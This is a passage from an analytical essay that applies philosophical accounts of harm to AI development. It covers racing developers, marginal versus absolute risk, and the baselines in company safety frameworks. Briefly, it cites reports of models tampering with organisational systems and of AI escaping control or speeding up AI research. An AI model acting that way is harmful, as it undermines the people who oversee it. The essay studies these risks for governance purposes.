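This works for a single product, but AI development involves many. Suppose that companies have released 20 models since 2023 and that each cost Marta £400 a year. Perry allows that a setback may be too slight to count as harm, and £400 is only a little over 1% of her income. If losses that small do not count, no release has harmed her, although together they have cut her earnings by a fifth. If we treat all the releases as one event, it has harmed her substantially. The historical account does not specify how to group the releases, and every company involved would prefer to have them assessed one at a time.

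### Cures that never arrive

Now suppose a government forbids the launch. Ana still has 40 years ahead of her, but she loses a chance of more, which was worth 17 years on average. The counterfactual test counts the ban as a serious harm to her, while the historical test counts it as no harm at all, since she is as healthy and safe as she was the day before.

Philosophers usually treat this kind of result as a difficulty for the counterfactual account, and call it the failure-to-benefit problem. In the best-known example, from Ben Bradley, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades Batman to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman had not decided to keep the clubs, so the counterfactual test implies that the decision harmed Robin, which hardly anybody believes. Unruh adds that people who lose something can generally claim compensation, while people who merely miss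 out on a benefit cannot. The historical account easily explains the difference, because Robin has as many golf clubs as before.

However, the counterfactual test does not treat every missing benefit as a harm. *Doing Harm* (Carlson, Johansson and Risberg, 2023) discusses a case in which Clark considers giving Jimmy $50 but decides against it. Without that decision, Clark might have forgotten about the money, and Jimmy would still have nothing. So the decision need not have harmed Jimmy. By the same reasoning, a company that briefly considered trying to cure cancer has not harmed today's cancer patients by dropping the idea. A ban on an imminent launch is different, because without the ban people would have had the benefits.

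Joel Feinberg thought that some missed benefits are harms. He imagined a woman who misses the Miss America pageant because someone wrongfully detains her. She would have won the pageant and a million dollars. In his view, the detention harms her without leaving her worse off than before, so the historical test must be wrong. Perry replies that she is worse off than before, because she has lost the option of entering the contest, and that loss is a setback to her autonomy. Perry treats the lost million as a consequence of this first harm, and thinks the same would be true if someone had innocently sent her to the wrong city.

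This reply may not extend to a general ban on launching an AI system. Perry also imagines that the head of the pageant cancels it for good financial reasons. The woman has again lost her chance, but he is unsure whether she has suffered harm, at least in the way she would have if the contest had gone ahead without her. A general ban is more like the cancelled pageant, because nobody singles Ana out and nobody else gets the extra years. A patient whom an official removes from a trial of an AI-designed drug, while the other patients stay in it, is more like the detained contestant.

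In 2022, Justin Klocksiem defended the counterfactual account by separating it from questions of responsibility. As Carlson and colleagues explain, he accepts that Robin suffers harm when Batman keeps the clubs but denies that Batman does harm to him. On his account, doing harm requires causal or moral responsibility for a "final" harm, one whose harmfulness does not depend on a further harm it produces. Stubbing a toe is harmful because it produces pain, and the pain is the final harm. People are causally responsible if they start a chain of causes that ends in the final harm, or contribute enough to one. They are morally responsible if they breach an obligation by causing the harm or by failing to prevent or reduce it. Batman is not responsible in either sense, because his role is passive and he does not owe Robin any clubs.

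If Klocksiem's defence works, a developer that shelves its own system does not harm Ana unless it was obliged to launch, even though she loses 17 expected years. The defence seems weaker for a government that stops an unwilling developer, because the government interferes with a process that was about to reach Ana, and that looks like more than a passive role.

Carlson and colleagues doubt that it works. One objection is linguistic. Someone who performs a kick kicks, and similarly, if Batman does something that is a harm to Robin, he surely harms Robin. They also ask what Robin's final harm could be, since he feels no pain. It would seemingly have to be a "negative event", such as Robin's not being as happy as the clubs would have made him. But if such events exist, people suffer a harm whenever they miss any benefit. Even someone who has just received $50 would suffer a harm by not receiving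 $1,000.

In their last case, Batman has bought two sets of clubs and gives Robin the slightly worse set, which is still very good. If he hadn't given Robin that set, he would have given him the better one. Klocksiem's view implies that Batman harms Robin here, though he would not have harmed him by keeping both sets. Similarly, suppose a developer plans to launch the general system, then changes its mind and releases a restricted medical version that adds five years to Ana's life. Klocksiem's principles imply that the developer harms Ana, and that it could have avoided harming her by releasing nothing. A view with that consequence cannot be a good guide to what developers should withhold.

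The historical account avoids these results, but it can seem too permissive towards people who block benefits. Unruh imagines that Ann prevents Bob from buying a lottery ticket that would have won. In her view, Bob suffers no harm, but Ann's behaviour may still be wrong, because actively preventing a benefit is worse than not providing one. In a footnote, Ann instead persuades Bob to put the money into his pension. He misses the same jackpot, but nobody would object. A ban on the launch falls between these two cases, because the government uses force but may be acting partly to protect Ana from a 5% chance of death.

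Withholding a cure looks much more like harm when people are already ill. Unruh thinks that if Ann stops an ambulance on its way to Bob, who is in pain, she has plausibly harmed him, since he stays in pain for longer. If she stops the van bringing his Christmas present, he merely goes without a present. For Ana, who is healthy, the launch is more like the present, while for someone dying of a disease that the system could cure, it is more like the ambulance. The ambulance comparison holds only if the cure exists, because an ambulance crew already knows what to do when it arrives.

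Taking away AI that people already use is also much harder to justify on the historical account. If a government switched off a diagnostic system that hospitals relied on, it would make some patients worse off than they were the month before. A government that wants to avoid doing harm therefore has a reason to act before people depend on a system, when it knows least about what the system can do.

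### Is slowing AI "a form of murder"?

Andreessen writes that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics. He claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI would have prevented are "a form of murder".

Andreessen needs something like the counterfactual account to reach that conclusion. People who die of cancer during a pause in AI development are worse off than before, so they can count as harmed on the historical account. But cancer kills them, just as the disease causes the decline in Slow Decline. The pause looks like a cause of their deaths only when we compare it with a world where a cure arrived in time. Even then, Perry would deny that the pause caused their deaths if it were simply a decision not to build, because he holds that pure omissions cannot be causes. A legal ban is an act, so Andreessen could compare it to stopping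 the ambulance. That is probably his best argument, but it would apply to a ban that kept a working treatment from particular patients. A rule that delays the training of a system is very different, because the system might later make discoveries, which might then lead to treatments.

The counterfactual account also lets Andreessen establish only harm, not murder. Murder is normally a wrongful and intentional killing, so he must also assume that failing to save people is morally the same as killing them. Some philosophers accept this, but it implies that Fiona Woollard is guilty of something like murder because she does not run a marathon for a life-saving charity, and that an investor is too if he backs a games company when the money could have paid for malaria drugs. Andreessen would hardly welcome this, since his manifesto defends markets in which people spend their money as they choose.

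Andreessen also makes factual assumptions. A writer for Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end, and whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine. The second question matters because a government could delay the most powerful general systems and leave medical tools alone. That would save some of the people Andreessen has in mind, but not those whose cures depend on the general systems.

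The first question is harder for him. In Ana's case, waiting five years for a safer launch slightly lengthened her expected life, provided the safety work went well. His objection to "any deceleration" is therefore too strong even on the account most favorable to him, although he could still object to a permanent ban, which would shorten Ana's expected life by 17 years. And if officials who delay a launch murder the people who die waiting, then a developer that launches too early murders everyone whom a few more years of safety work would have saved.

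## Does a developer harm anyone if a rival would have built the same AI?

A common defence of building frontier AI is that if one company stopped, another would carry on. If that is true, cancelling the developer's launch would leave Ana with a rival's launch instead of 40 quiet years, and the counterfactual test has to use the rival's launch as its baseline. Lawyers and philosophers faced the same problem long before AI, mostly in cases about fires, bullets and poison.

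### Two fires

In *Kingston v. Chicago & N. W. Ry. Co* (1927), a Wisconsin case, sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with a second fire of unknown origin. The combined fire then burned the plaintiff's property. This is a case of overdetermination, because either fire would have destroyed the property without the other.

Suppose a different careless person started each fire. If either had been careful, the other's fire would still have destroyed the property. On the counterfactual test, then, neither person harmed anyone, even though the owner lost everything. On the causal historical test, both harmed her, because each fire helped to make her worse off than she was before.

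Perry alters the case so that the fires never meet. The first fire burns the house down, and on its way consumes fuel that the second needed to get there. Without the first fire, the second would have reached the house at exactly the same moment. This is pre-emption, in which one cause produces a bad result that a second cause would otherwise have produced. On the counterfactual test, the person who started the first fire did not harm the owner, because she would not have had her house even a minute longer without it. Perry thinks it indisputable that this person harmed her, and the historical test gives the same result. Whoever started the second fire harmed nobody, since that fire never reached the house.

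The Wisconsin court held the railway liable for the whole loss. Owen reasoned that if each of two wrongdoers could plead the other's wrong as a defence, both would escape liability and the victim would go uncompensated. He allowed that a defendant might be excused if its fire had merged with one started by lightning or with a far larger fire, but the defendant would have to prove this, and the railway had not tried. A rival's decision to build the same AI is a company's choice, not a natural event like lightning, so on Owen's reasoning it gives the developer no defence. His rule applies only to wrongdoers, however, and the developer and its critics disagree about whether it is wrong to launch a system with a 5% risk.

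### The doomed plane

Joel Feinberg discussed a case in which the second cause would have been far worse than the first. A taxi driver negligently hits another car on the way to the airport. His passenger breaks a leg and misses his flight, and the plane crashes soon after take-off, killing everyone on board. If the driver had been careful, the passenger would have caught the flight and died. On the counterfactual test, the driver did not harm the passenger and instead benefited him greatly.

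Feinberg resisted this conclusion. He pointed out that between the accident and the plane crash, the passenger was worse off than he would have been with a careful driver. Feinberg concluded that the driver did harm him for that short time, and that it is fair to hold the driver responsible for the broken leg afterwards too, because only a fluke cut the harm short. Perry sees no reason to confine the comparison to that interval. The counterfactual test includes everything that would have happened, including the plane crash, and by that measure the passenger was already better off when the taxi hit the other car. Feinberg's answer also fails in the case of two fires that arrive at the same moment, because there is no interval between them.

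A developer could not use the part of Feinberg's answer about flukes and would not want to, because the taxi driver knew nothing about the plane, while the developer expects the rival's launch and gives it as the reason for going first. The developer is more like a driver who breaks his passenger's leg on purpose to keep him off the plane. Perry says that this version raises the different question of whether the injury was justified.

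### Ana and the rival

Suppose that if the developer holds back, a rival immediately launches a similar system with an 8% chance of killing everyone. Ana would then have 0.92 × 60 = 55.2 expected years, against 57 if the developer launches. On the counterfactual baseline, the developer therefore benefits her by 1.8 expected years. But the developer also causes the 5% risk she now faces, and if the system kills her, the developer will have caused her death and the rival will have caused nothing, however reckless its plans were.

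After a disaster, the developer's counterfactual excuse depends on why its system failed. If the two systems would fail for unrelated reasons, Ana would have survived the rival's system in 92% of the cases in which the developer's system kills her. In those cases the developer has deprived her of 60 years of life, even though its launch improved her prospects beforehand. But if both companies rely on the same flawed method, the rival's system would probably have killed her too, and on the counterfactual test the developer has done her little or no harm. The excuse is therefore strongest when the technology is unsafe whoever builds it, yet it seems odd to excuse a developer for using such technology.

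### When does preventing something worse excuse a harm?

The push in Near Accident skins your knee but saves you from the car. Immerman concludes that we can't ignore what other people are about to do when we decide how to act. Defenders of the historical test can agree, since they can say that saving your life justifies injuring your knee. On either view, the person who pushed you did nothing wrong, and the developer would like to be in the same position.

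Preventing a worse outcome counts in someone's favor only if the threat of it comes from somebody else. In a case by Alastair Norcross, the basketball coach Bobby Knight chokes a philosopher named Phil over an imagined slight. Knight would have dismembered Phil if he had not been learning to control his anger, so the counterfactual test implies that the choking does not harm Phil. Immerman takes this to show that a good baseline must be neutral, and dismemberment by the same man is not. Similarly, a company could hardly claim credit for a launch with a 5% risk because it would otherwise have launched a version with a 10% risk.

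The rival's risk also has to be real, and the developer's launch has to remove it. If the rival launches anyway, Ana faces both risks. If they are independent, she has a 0.95 × 0.92 = 87.4% chance of surviving both launches, which gives her only 52.4 expected years.

| If the developer holds back | If it launches | Effect of launching on Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Rival launches at once (55.2 years) | Rival gives up (57 years) | gain of 1.8 years |
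| Rival launches at once (55.2 years) | Rival launches as well (52.4 years) | loss of 2.8 years |
| Both wait 2.3 years, then one launches at 2.4% risk (57.5 years) | Rival gives up (57 years) | loss of 6 months |

If the rival is certain to launch unless something stops it, going first helps Ana only if a successful launch has at least a 60% chance of stopping the rival. A successful first launch does little good if she still faces the danger from the rival's launch.

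The developer does not need to be certain what the rival will do, though. Suppose the developer could wait 2.3 years for a safer launch, but the rival might launch at once if the developer waits. If launching now would make the rival give up, it is better for Ana as long as the chance of the rival launching is above a threshold slightly higher than 20%. A cautious developer with a reckless competitor may therefore have a good counterfactual case for hurrying.

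There may also be a gentler way to save you, such as shouting. Neil Feit defends the counterfactual result about Knight by comparing him with someone who tortures a victim to prevent a third person from doing so more severely. Jedenheim Edling (2021), in *A new principle of plural harm*, reports Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg's reply that if the lesser torturer could have prevented all the torture, it is implausible that he did no harm. Similarly, a developer that could have persuaded its rival to wait, or supported a law to stop them both, can only weakly claim that it did just what was needed to protect Ana.

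*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control, and that the least cautious actor may determine the outcome. A rival with an 8% risk is mild by comparison. The American Enterprise Institute pointed out that soon after a public call for a moratorium on superintelligence, the head of Alibaba announced a roadmap towards it, with over $53 billion in investments. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts this episode but also presents a game-theory model in which a moratorium is, under certain conditions, in each state's own interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if other countries are not planning to build artificial general intelligence rapidly, there is no urgent need to race them to it. The claim that a rival would launch is a prediction about what people will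 choose, and the developer has a commercial interest in making that prediction.

### Harm that several developers do together

Some defenders of the counterfactual test accept that neither fire-starter harms the owner but say that the two together do. The idea goes back to Derek Parfit, and its best-known version is Feit's account of plural harm. In the standard example, X and Y shoot Z at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Z would have been better off if neither had fired, so on this account the two shots together harm him, although neither does on its own.

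The test needs a rule to exclude irrelevant events, because Z would also have been better off if neither X nor Y had fired and a nearby blackbird had not sung. Feit requires that no smaller part of the group would pass the test, which excludes the blackbird. If three people shoot Z and it takes two bullets to kill him, each pair of shots passes. Feit combines the pairs, so all three shots together harm Z.

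Judging the developers as a group works well for some disasters involving three developers. Suppose each releases a model that gives a terrorist all the help needed for an attack, the terrorist uses all three, and Ana dies. No single developer made a difference, but together they harmed her. If the attack had instead needed help from two of the models, and any two would have been enough, Feit's rule for combining groups would still include all three developers in the group that harmed her.

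Grouping events works less well when one launch pre-empts others. If one developer's launch kills Ana while two rivals stand ready to launch, the group contains only one launch. Feit deals with Knight by adding the states of mind that would have led him to dismember Phil, and the equivalent here is to add the rivals' preparations. The launch and the preparations then harm Ana together, but this treats the company that killed her the same way as two companies that never released anything.

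Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, make a similar complaint with a case called Late Shooter. X shoots Z dead, and Y then fires into the corpse. Had X not fired, Y's shot would have killed Z. On every version of plural harm they consider, Y's shot belongs to the group of events that harms Z, even though Z was already dead when Y fired. Evidently, an event can belong to a group that harms someone without itself harming anyone.

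Another difficulty arises when one act provokes the other. In a case from Norcross, X tricks a man into drinking a deadly poison. The bitter taste sends him to a soda machine, where Y shoots him dead. Removing X's act alone would have saved him, since he would not have gone to the machine, so on Feit's account Y's shot does not belong to any group of acts that harms him. Jedenheim Edling thinks this excuses Y too easily. He replaces Feit's rule about smaller groups with a test of whether the victim would have been any better off if only one of the acts had occurred. Y's shot would have been fatal without the poison, so it now belongs to the group. On this version, a company that built a lethal system only because a competitor had started first could not put all the blame on the competitor.

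Carlson and colleagues argue that both accounts fail in a case involving two painkillers. A man with a terrible headache takes two pills, which cure it but give him mild heartburn. Either pill alone would have cured the headache without the heartburn. He would have been better off taking only one, so each pill harms him, and both accounts then imply that the two together harm him. But he would have been worse off taking neither, so by the matching account of benefit the two together also benefit him, and nothing can be both a harm and a benefit overall. The same problem could arise with two medical AI systems if either alone would provide all the cures and having both adds a small risk.

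We could repair the account by no longer combining harmful acts into larger harmful groups, but it would then miss clear cases of joint harm. Suppose two people each inject a victim with a substance that is safe alone but lethal in combination with the other. The victim would have survived if either injection had been missing, so each person harms him, but without the rule for combining we can't say that they harm him together. Carlson and colleagues conclude that harming someone means negatively affecting their well-being, and that no purely counterfactual account can capture this. Their conclusion supports looking at causes, but it doesn't settle whether we should compare Ana with how she was before.

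Björn Petersson, who defends the ordinary counterfactual test, objects that plural harm conflicts with a main reason for accepting that test, the idea that harming someone means making a difference for the worse. He thinks anyone who keeps the test should accept what it implies about the two shooters.

### The argument over marginal risk

In a 2026 post, David Krueger, an AI researcher and critic of the race to superintelligence, attacked the idea of marginal risk, which some company policies use. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, which here includes what other developers are already doing. Krueger compared a developer to a virus laboratory so careless that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. He argued that this would be unacceptable even if another laboratory were equally careless. He also argued that because there are only three to ten frontier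 developers, one developer's share should be about a third to a tenth of the total risk, and that even a tenth of a serious risk of extinction would be far too much.

A commenter replied that one developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than its share. In the commenter's model, three developers each have an 80% chance of building a superintelligence capable of killing everyone. The first to succeed has a 10% chance of having made its system safe, and a safe system protects the world from later ones. The chance that at least one developer succeeds is 1 − 0.2³ = 99.2%, so the chance of catastrophe is 0.9 × 99.2% = 89.3%. With only two developers it would be 86.4%, so the third adds 2.9 percentage points.

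By the same arithmetic, a single developer would create a 72% risk, and a second would add 14.4 points. But the developers in the model are identical, so each can truthfully call itself the third. Their three marginal risks add up to less than 9 points of an 89-point danger, and the counterfactual test doesn't attribute the other 80 or so to any individual developer. This is the same problem as in *Kingston*, with probabilities in place of fires. On the causal historical test, by contrast, whichever company's system kills people has harmed them, regardless of the order in which the developers are counted.

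Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple and amended the post. He compared a disaster with more than one sufficient cause to drawing two aces when you need only one. He added that developers use similar technology, so their systems may all be safe or all be dangerous, which also reduces any one developer's contribution. But the commenter also thought the simple calculation missed that an extra competitor may push the others to take more risks.

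Another commenter said that Krueger was criticising the wrong argument, because nobody justifies building general AI by saying that they add only a little risk. Developers do it, the commenter said, because they think their own participation improves the odds of a good future. Krueger answered that he was criticising the use of marginal risk as an established concept in policy, not particular people's reasons for their work. The commenter's point still matters, because a developer that improves the odds, like the one that gives Ana 1.8 extra years, has a much better defence than one that makes them slightly worse.

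Yet every developer in a race could be right about this while the race as a whole is bad for Ana. Jedenheim Edling mentions a case in which two people each press a button and cause someone horrible pain. If only one had pressed, the pain would have been much worse, but if neither had, there would have been none. Suppose that three AI developers share their safety research, and that one launches at a 5% risk. If any of them had dropped out, the others would have lost its research and launched at 6%, leaving Ana with 56.4 expected years instead of 57. Each developer has therefore added about seven months to her life expectancy. But if all three had waited for the safer launch, she would have had 57.5 years, so together they have reduced her life expectancy by six months.

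Plural harm is most useful here because it explains how three helpful companies can together do harm. But it does not settle which baseline to use. If nobody would ever have launched without the race, the same three companies have together given Ana 17 extra years.

### Judging the policy

A counterfactualist can also judge the policy behind individual launches, which is roughly to launch whenever a rival otherwise would. When every company follows that policy, each can justify its launches by pointing to the others. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) makes this point about companies that mistreat digital copies of human brains for fear of losing a technological race. Companies that act on this fear create the competition they are afraid of. The paper adds that the front runner has a special duty not to intensify such a race.

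Scott Alexander is less sure that people must follow a good general policy when others ignore it. In *What Deontological Bars?* (2026), an essay about rules that hold even when breaking them seems beneficial, he considers supporting a lab whose product has an 80% chance of ending the world because its competitor's has a 90% chance. He mentions a poll that asked whether people would become concentration camp guards if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as their colleagues. The prisoners might prefer the milder guard, but almost everyone would say that the guard still harms some of them.

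Alexander's tentative rule is to avoid doing what would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so far that following it means cooperating while your enemies exploit you. This allows Ukraine to keep its army, even though the world would be better if every country disbanded theirs. He thinks the norm against supporting AI companies broke down long ago, so backing the safest one is permissible. He admits that the same reasoning would justify taking the guard's job, which is a serious objection to the rule.

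Armies and AI companies may also differ in how much they can change what their rivals do. Suppose two developers would each gladly wait if the other did. Each can truthfully say that if it held back, the other would still launch. Both statements would become false if the two made a binding agreement to wait, or if each convinced the other that it would stop as soon as the other stopped. Each developer therefore has some control, long before launch day, over what would happen if it didn't launch.

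The answer also depends on which of the developer's acts we are judging. A developer may be like someone who distracts a driver and then pushes you out of the way of the car. Suppose the rival entered the race only because the developer did, and without the race any launch would have come 2.3 years later and at lower risk. Launching first still gains Ana 1.8 years compared with letting the rival do so, but she is six months worse off than if the developer had never started the race.

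## Which baselines do AI companies use when they judge the risk of a new model?

Companies that build frontier AI also have to choose a baseline when they decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. Many publish a frontier safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. These frameworks concern risk rather than harm, and they involve baselines because they distinguish absolute from marginal risk.

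Absolute risk is the total risk that a model or the whole industry poses, while marginal risk, the idea that Krueger attacked, is only the risk that a model adds to a baseline. In Ana's case, the launch has an absolute risk of 5%, and its marginal risk is also 5 percentage points compared with a world where nobody launches. If a rival with an 8% risk would launch anyway, and the two risks are independent, the developer's launch raises the total from 8% to 12.6%, a marginal risk of 4.6 points. If the launch makes the rival give up, the total falls from 8% to 5%, a marginal risk of minus 3 points. Because the same launch can have such different marginal risks, a marginal risk figure means little unless the baseline is stated.

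### What companies compare a new model with

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a 2025 review by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London, describes four baselines.

One baseline is what a person can do without AI. Evaluators might give some novices a model and others only a search engine, then see which group gets further with a laboratory task. This comparison is counterfactual, but its alternative has become unlikely, because someone who can't use the new model will probably use another one.

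A historical baseline is the world of an earlier year, often 2023. It stays fixed while the technology advances, so it shows how much the risk has grown since then.

A company's own previous model is a historical baseline too, but this baseline changes with every release. The UK's AI Security Institute used it in 2024 when testing an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The previous model can also serve as a rough counterfactual, since customers would have kept using it if the company had released nothing.

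When a company uses a competitor's model as its counterfactual baseline, it assumes that a would-be attacker would use that model if the company withheld its own. Nobody can observe what would happen in that case, so the company has to infer it from what is already on the market.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) sorts baselines into two groups. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' policies and found that companies do not consistently specify which kind they use. They recommend that companies specify the baseline, disclose more about what drives the risk, and be ready to reduce the industry's total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

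A pre-AI baseline can be historical or counterfactual. "The world of 2023" might mean conditions as they were that year, or today's conditions without any of the newer models. If companies that sell synthetic DNA have tightened their checks since 2023, for example, the counterfactual baseline is safer than the historical one, and a new model will look more dangerous compared with it.

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. The evidence is weaker for some of these. Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, which anyone can download. Amazon considers whether a model gives material help beyond public research or existing tools "such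 as internet search". It is unclear whether those tools include other companies' models.

### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". This is an absolute standard, so it does not become easier to meet when competitors are less careful.

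Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, though. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic said it would loosen its restrictions only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception so that it might also lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It promised that in such a case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that the exception made all the commitments conditional in principle, although many people had understood the promise to pause as binding.

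In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and made the competitor problem central to it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents this as a collective-action problem because the total risk depends on several developers. It argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, the least careful will set the pace, and the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for. The new policy therefore depends partly on a forecast of how rivals would respond to a pause.

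Anthropic (2026) also gave more practical reasons for the change. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. And one company might be unable to achieve some of the strongest safeguards alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND had called "currently not possible".

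According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's old policy defaulted to a high level of future safeguards, which the company would lower only if competitors did not adopt similar ones. The rewritten policy has a lower default, and Anthropic will go higher only if others do too or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but security against theft by state-level attackers became a recommendation to the whole industry.

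Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They came to accept it because they thought an honest statement of the company's limits was better than a promise it would not keep. They add that under the old policy, a company that wanted to proceed would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. That incentive remains, though Anthropic now has to do more before it can rely on the argument.

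Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when the company updated its policy page on 2 December. It uses several baselines for different purposes. One threshold concerns models that could help a well-funded team create new chemical or biological weapons by replacing one of the few world-leading specialists whom the team would "otherwise" have to recruit. A footnote to "otherwise" gives the example of a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. Because this counterfactual is tied to a past date, competitors' newer models don't make the threshold harder to reach.

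Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research uses both a counterfactual and a historical baseline. One way to meet it is for automation to cause a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. In July, Anthropic clarified how this applies when other sources of progress are drying up. If AI tools keep progress steady when it would otherwise have fallen to half its former pace, they have doubled the pace compared with the counterfactual, but the threshold is not met because progress is no faster than before. Perry rejected a combined test like this for harm, but Anthropic has the narrower purpose of detecting the start of runaway acceleration, and steady progress is weak evidence of that. The test could still miss a large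 contribution from AI if something else slowed progress at the same time.

Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For each type of threat, the report must analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic must acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risks from other developers' models. If it finds that the industry's absolute risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what part the comparison played in its decision. It must also explain what benefits it expects from continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

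If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to oversee the company. Anthropic does not define "a major role", so the rule's effect depends largely on who decides whether marginal risk has played one. Still, the rule prevents the two executives from openly relying on a competitor's behaviour without anyone else's consent.

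Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, takes the absolute approach in claims such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". (Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend.) According to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), the company raised its rating for one group of smaller hazards, such as models tampering with an organisation's systems, from "very low" to "low" after cybersecurity incidents. Verbal ratings like these help track changes, but two readers could agree that a risk is "low" and have very different probabilities in mind.

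These rules may soon matter more. *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that Anthropic warned in October that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. A few days later, *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported that Anthropic expected future models might soon reach its threshold for AI research, although current ones had not. Anthropic's original policy called for a pause if safeguards were inadequate. The company now promises to delay as needed if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors can all make a strong case that their own models are safe and it cannot yet make an equally strong one. Otherwise, it says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

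### OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model with more than "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. That changed with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under its section on marginal risk, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own systems if another developer releases a dangerously capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

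The last condition limits how far standards can fall, but the limit depends on the least careful developer. If that developer's safeguards block 60% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's block 95%, OpenAI could go down to 61% without breaking this condition. The requirement not to meaningfully increase the overall risk would have to prevent such a drop.

OpenAI uses historical baselines to decide which models are dangerous. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. "Counterfactual" is a little misleading here, since nobody today is limited to the tools of 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. For AI that improves AI, OpenAI's baselines are its researchers' productivity and the pace of progress in 2024. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance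 Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet new legal requirements, keeps the 2021 baseline.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, did not mention competitors' models. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the safety measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones, then removed that sentence in September. Under version 3.1 (April 2026), the newest it lists, the company considers what other public models can do and how well protected they are when it decides whether the risk of misuse is acceptable. It reasons that if similar models have few safeguards, releasing one more probably adds little risk.

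Google does not list other public models among the factors for judging safeguards on models that could automate AI research, although it may compare security against theft with what others provide. It makes sense to treat this risk differently from misuse, because a terrorist who already has one suitable model may gain little from another, whereas each additional system that could escape human control adds to the danger.

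Meta went furthest in its February 2025 framework by including the comparison in the definition of its critical threshold. A model met the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, meaning that the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applied this in practice. Taken literally, this definition is the counterfactual test, and it has the same problem with overdetermination as in the two-fires case.

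The stage at which a company considers its competitors therefore matters. Anthropic and OpenAI can recognise a model as dangerous by comparing it with a baseline from an earlier year, and that danger stays on record even if they then argue that a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards or a release. Under Meta's definition, a dangerous model could stop counting as critical as soon as someone else released an equally dangerous one.

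### Ten small steps

Alaga and Chen warn that with post-AI baselines, each model may look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. To see how, take a 2023 model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe during its time in use, followed by ten releases that are each 10% riskier than the last. The figures are invented:

| Release | Risk | Points added since previous release | Increase since 2023 |
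|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 | 10% |
| 5th | 1.61% | 0.15 | 61% |
| 8th | 2.14% | 0.19 | 114% |
| 10th | 2.59% | 0.24 | 159% |

The tenth model is about 2.6 times as risky as the 2023 one, since 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59. All ten would be allowed under a rule that no release may add more than a quarter of a percentage point to the risk, but the eighth would break a rule that no model may be more than twice as risky as the 2023 one.

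The risk also accumulates across releases. If each release's risk is independent of the others, the chance that at least one of the ten causes a catastrophe is about 16%. Two competitors could take turns, each releasing a model slightly riskier than the other's latest, so that each is responsible for only five of the ten steps. This resembles Marta's loss of £400 with every new model, except that a company that uses its competitor's model as the baseline may never add up the losses.

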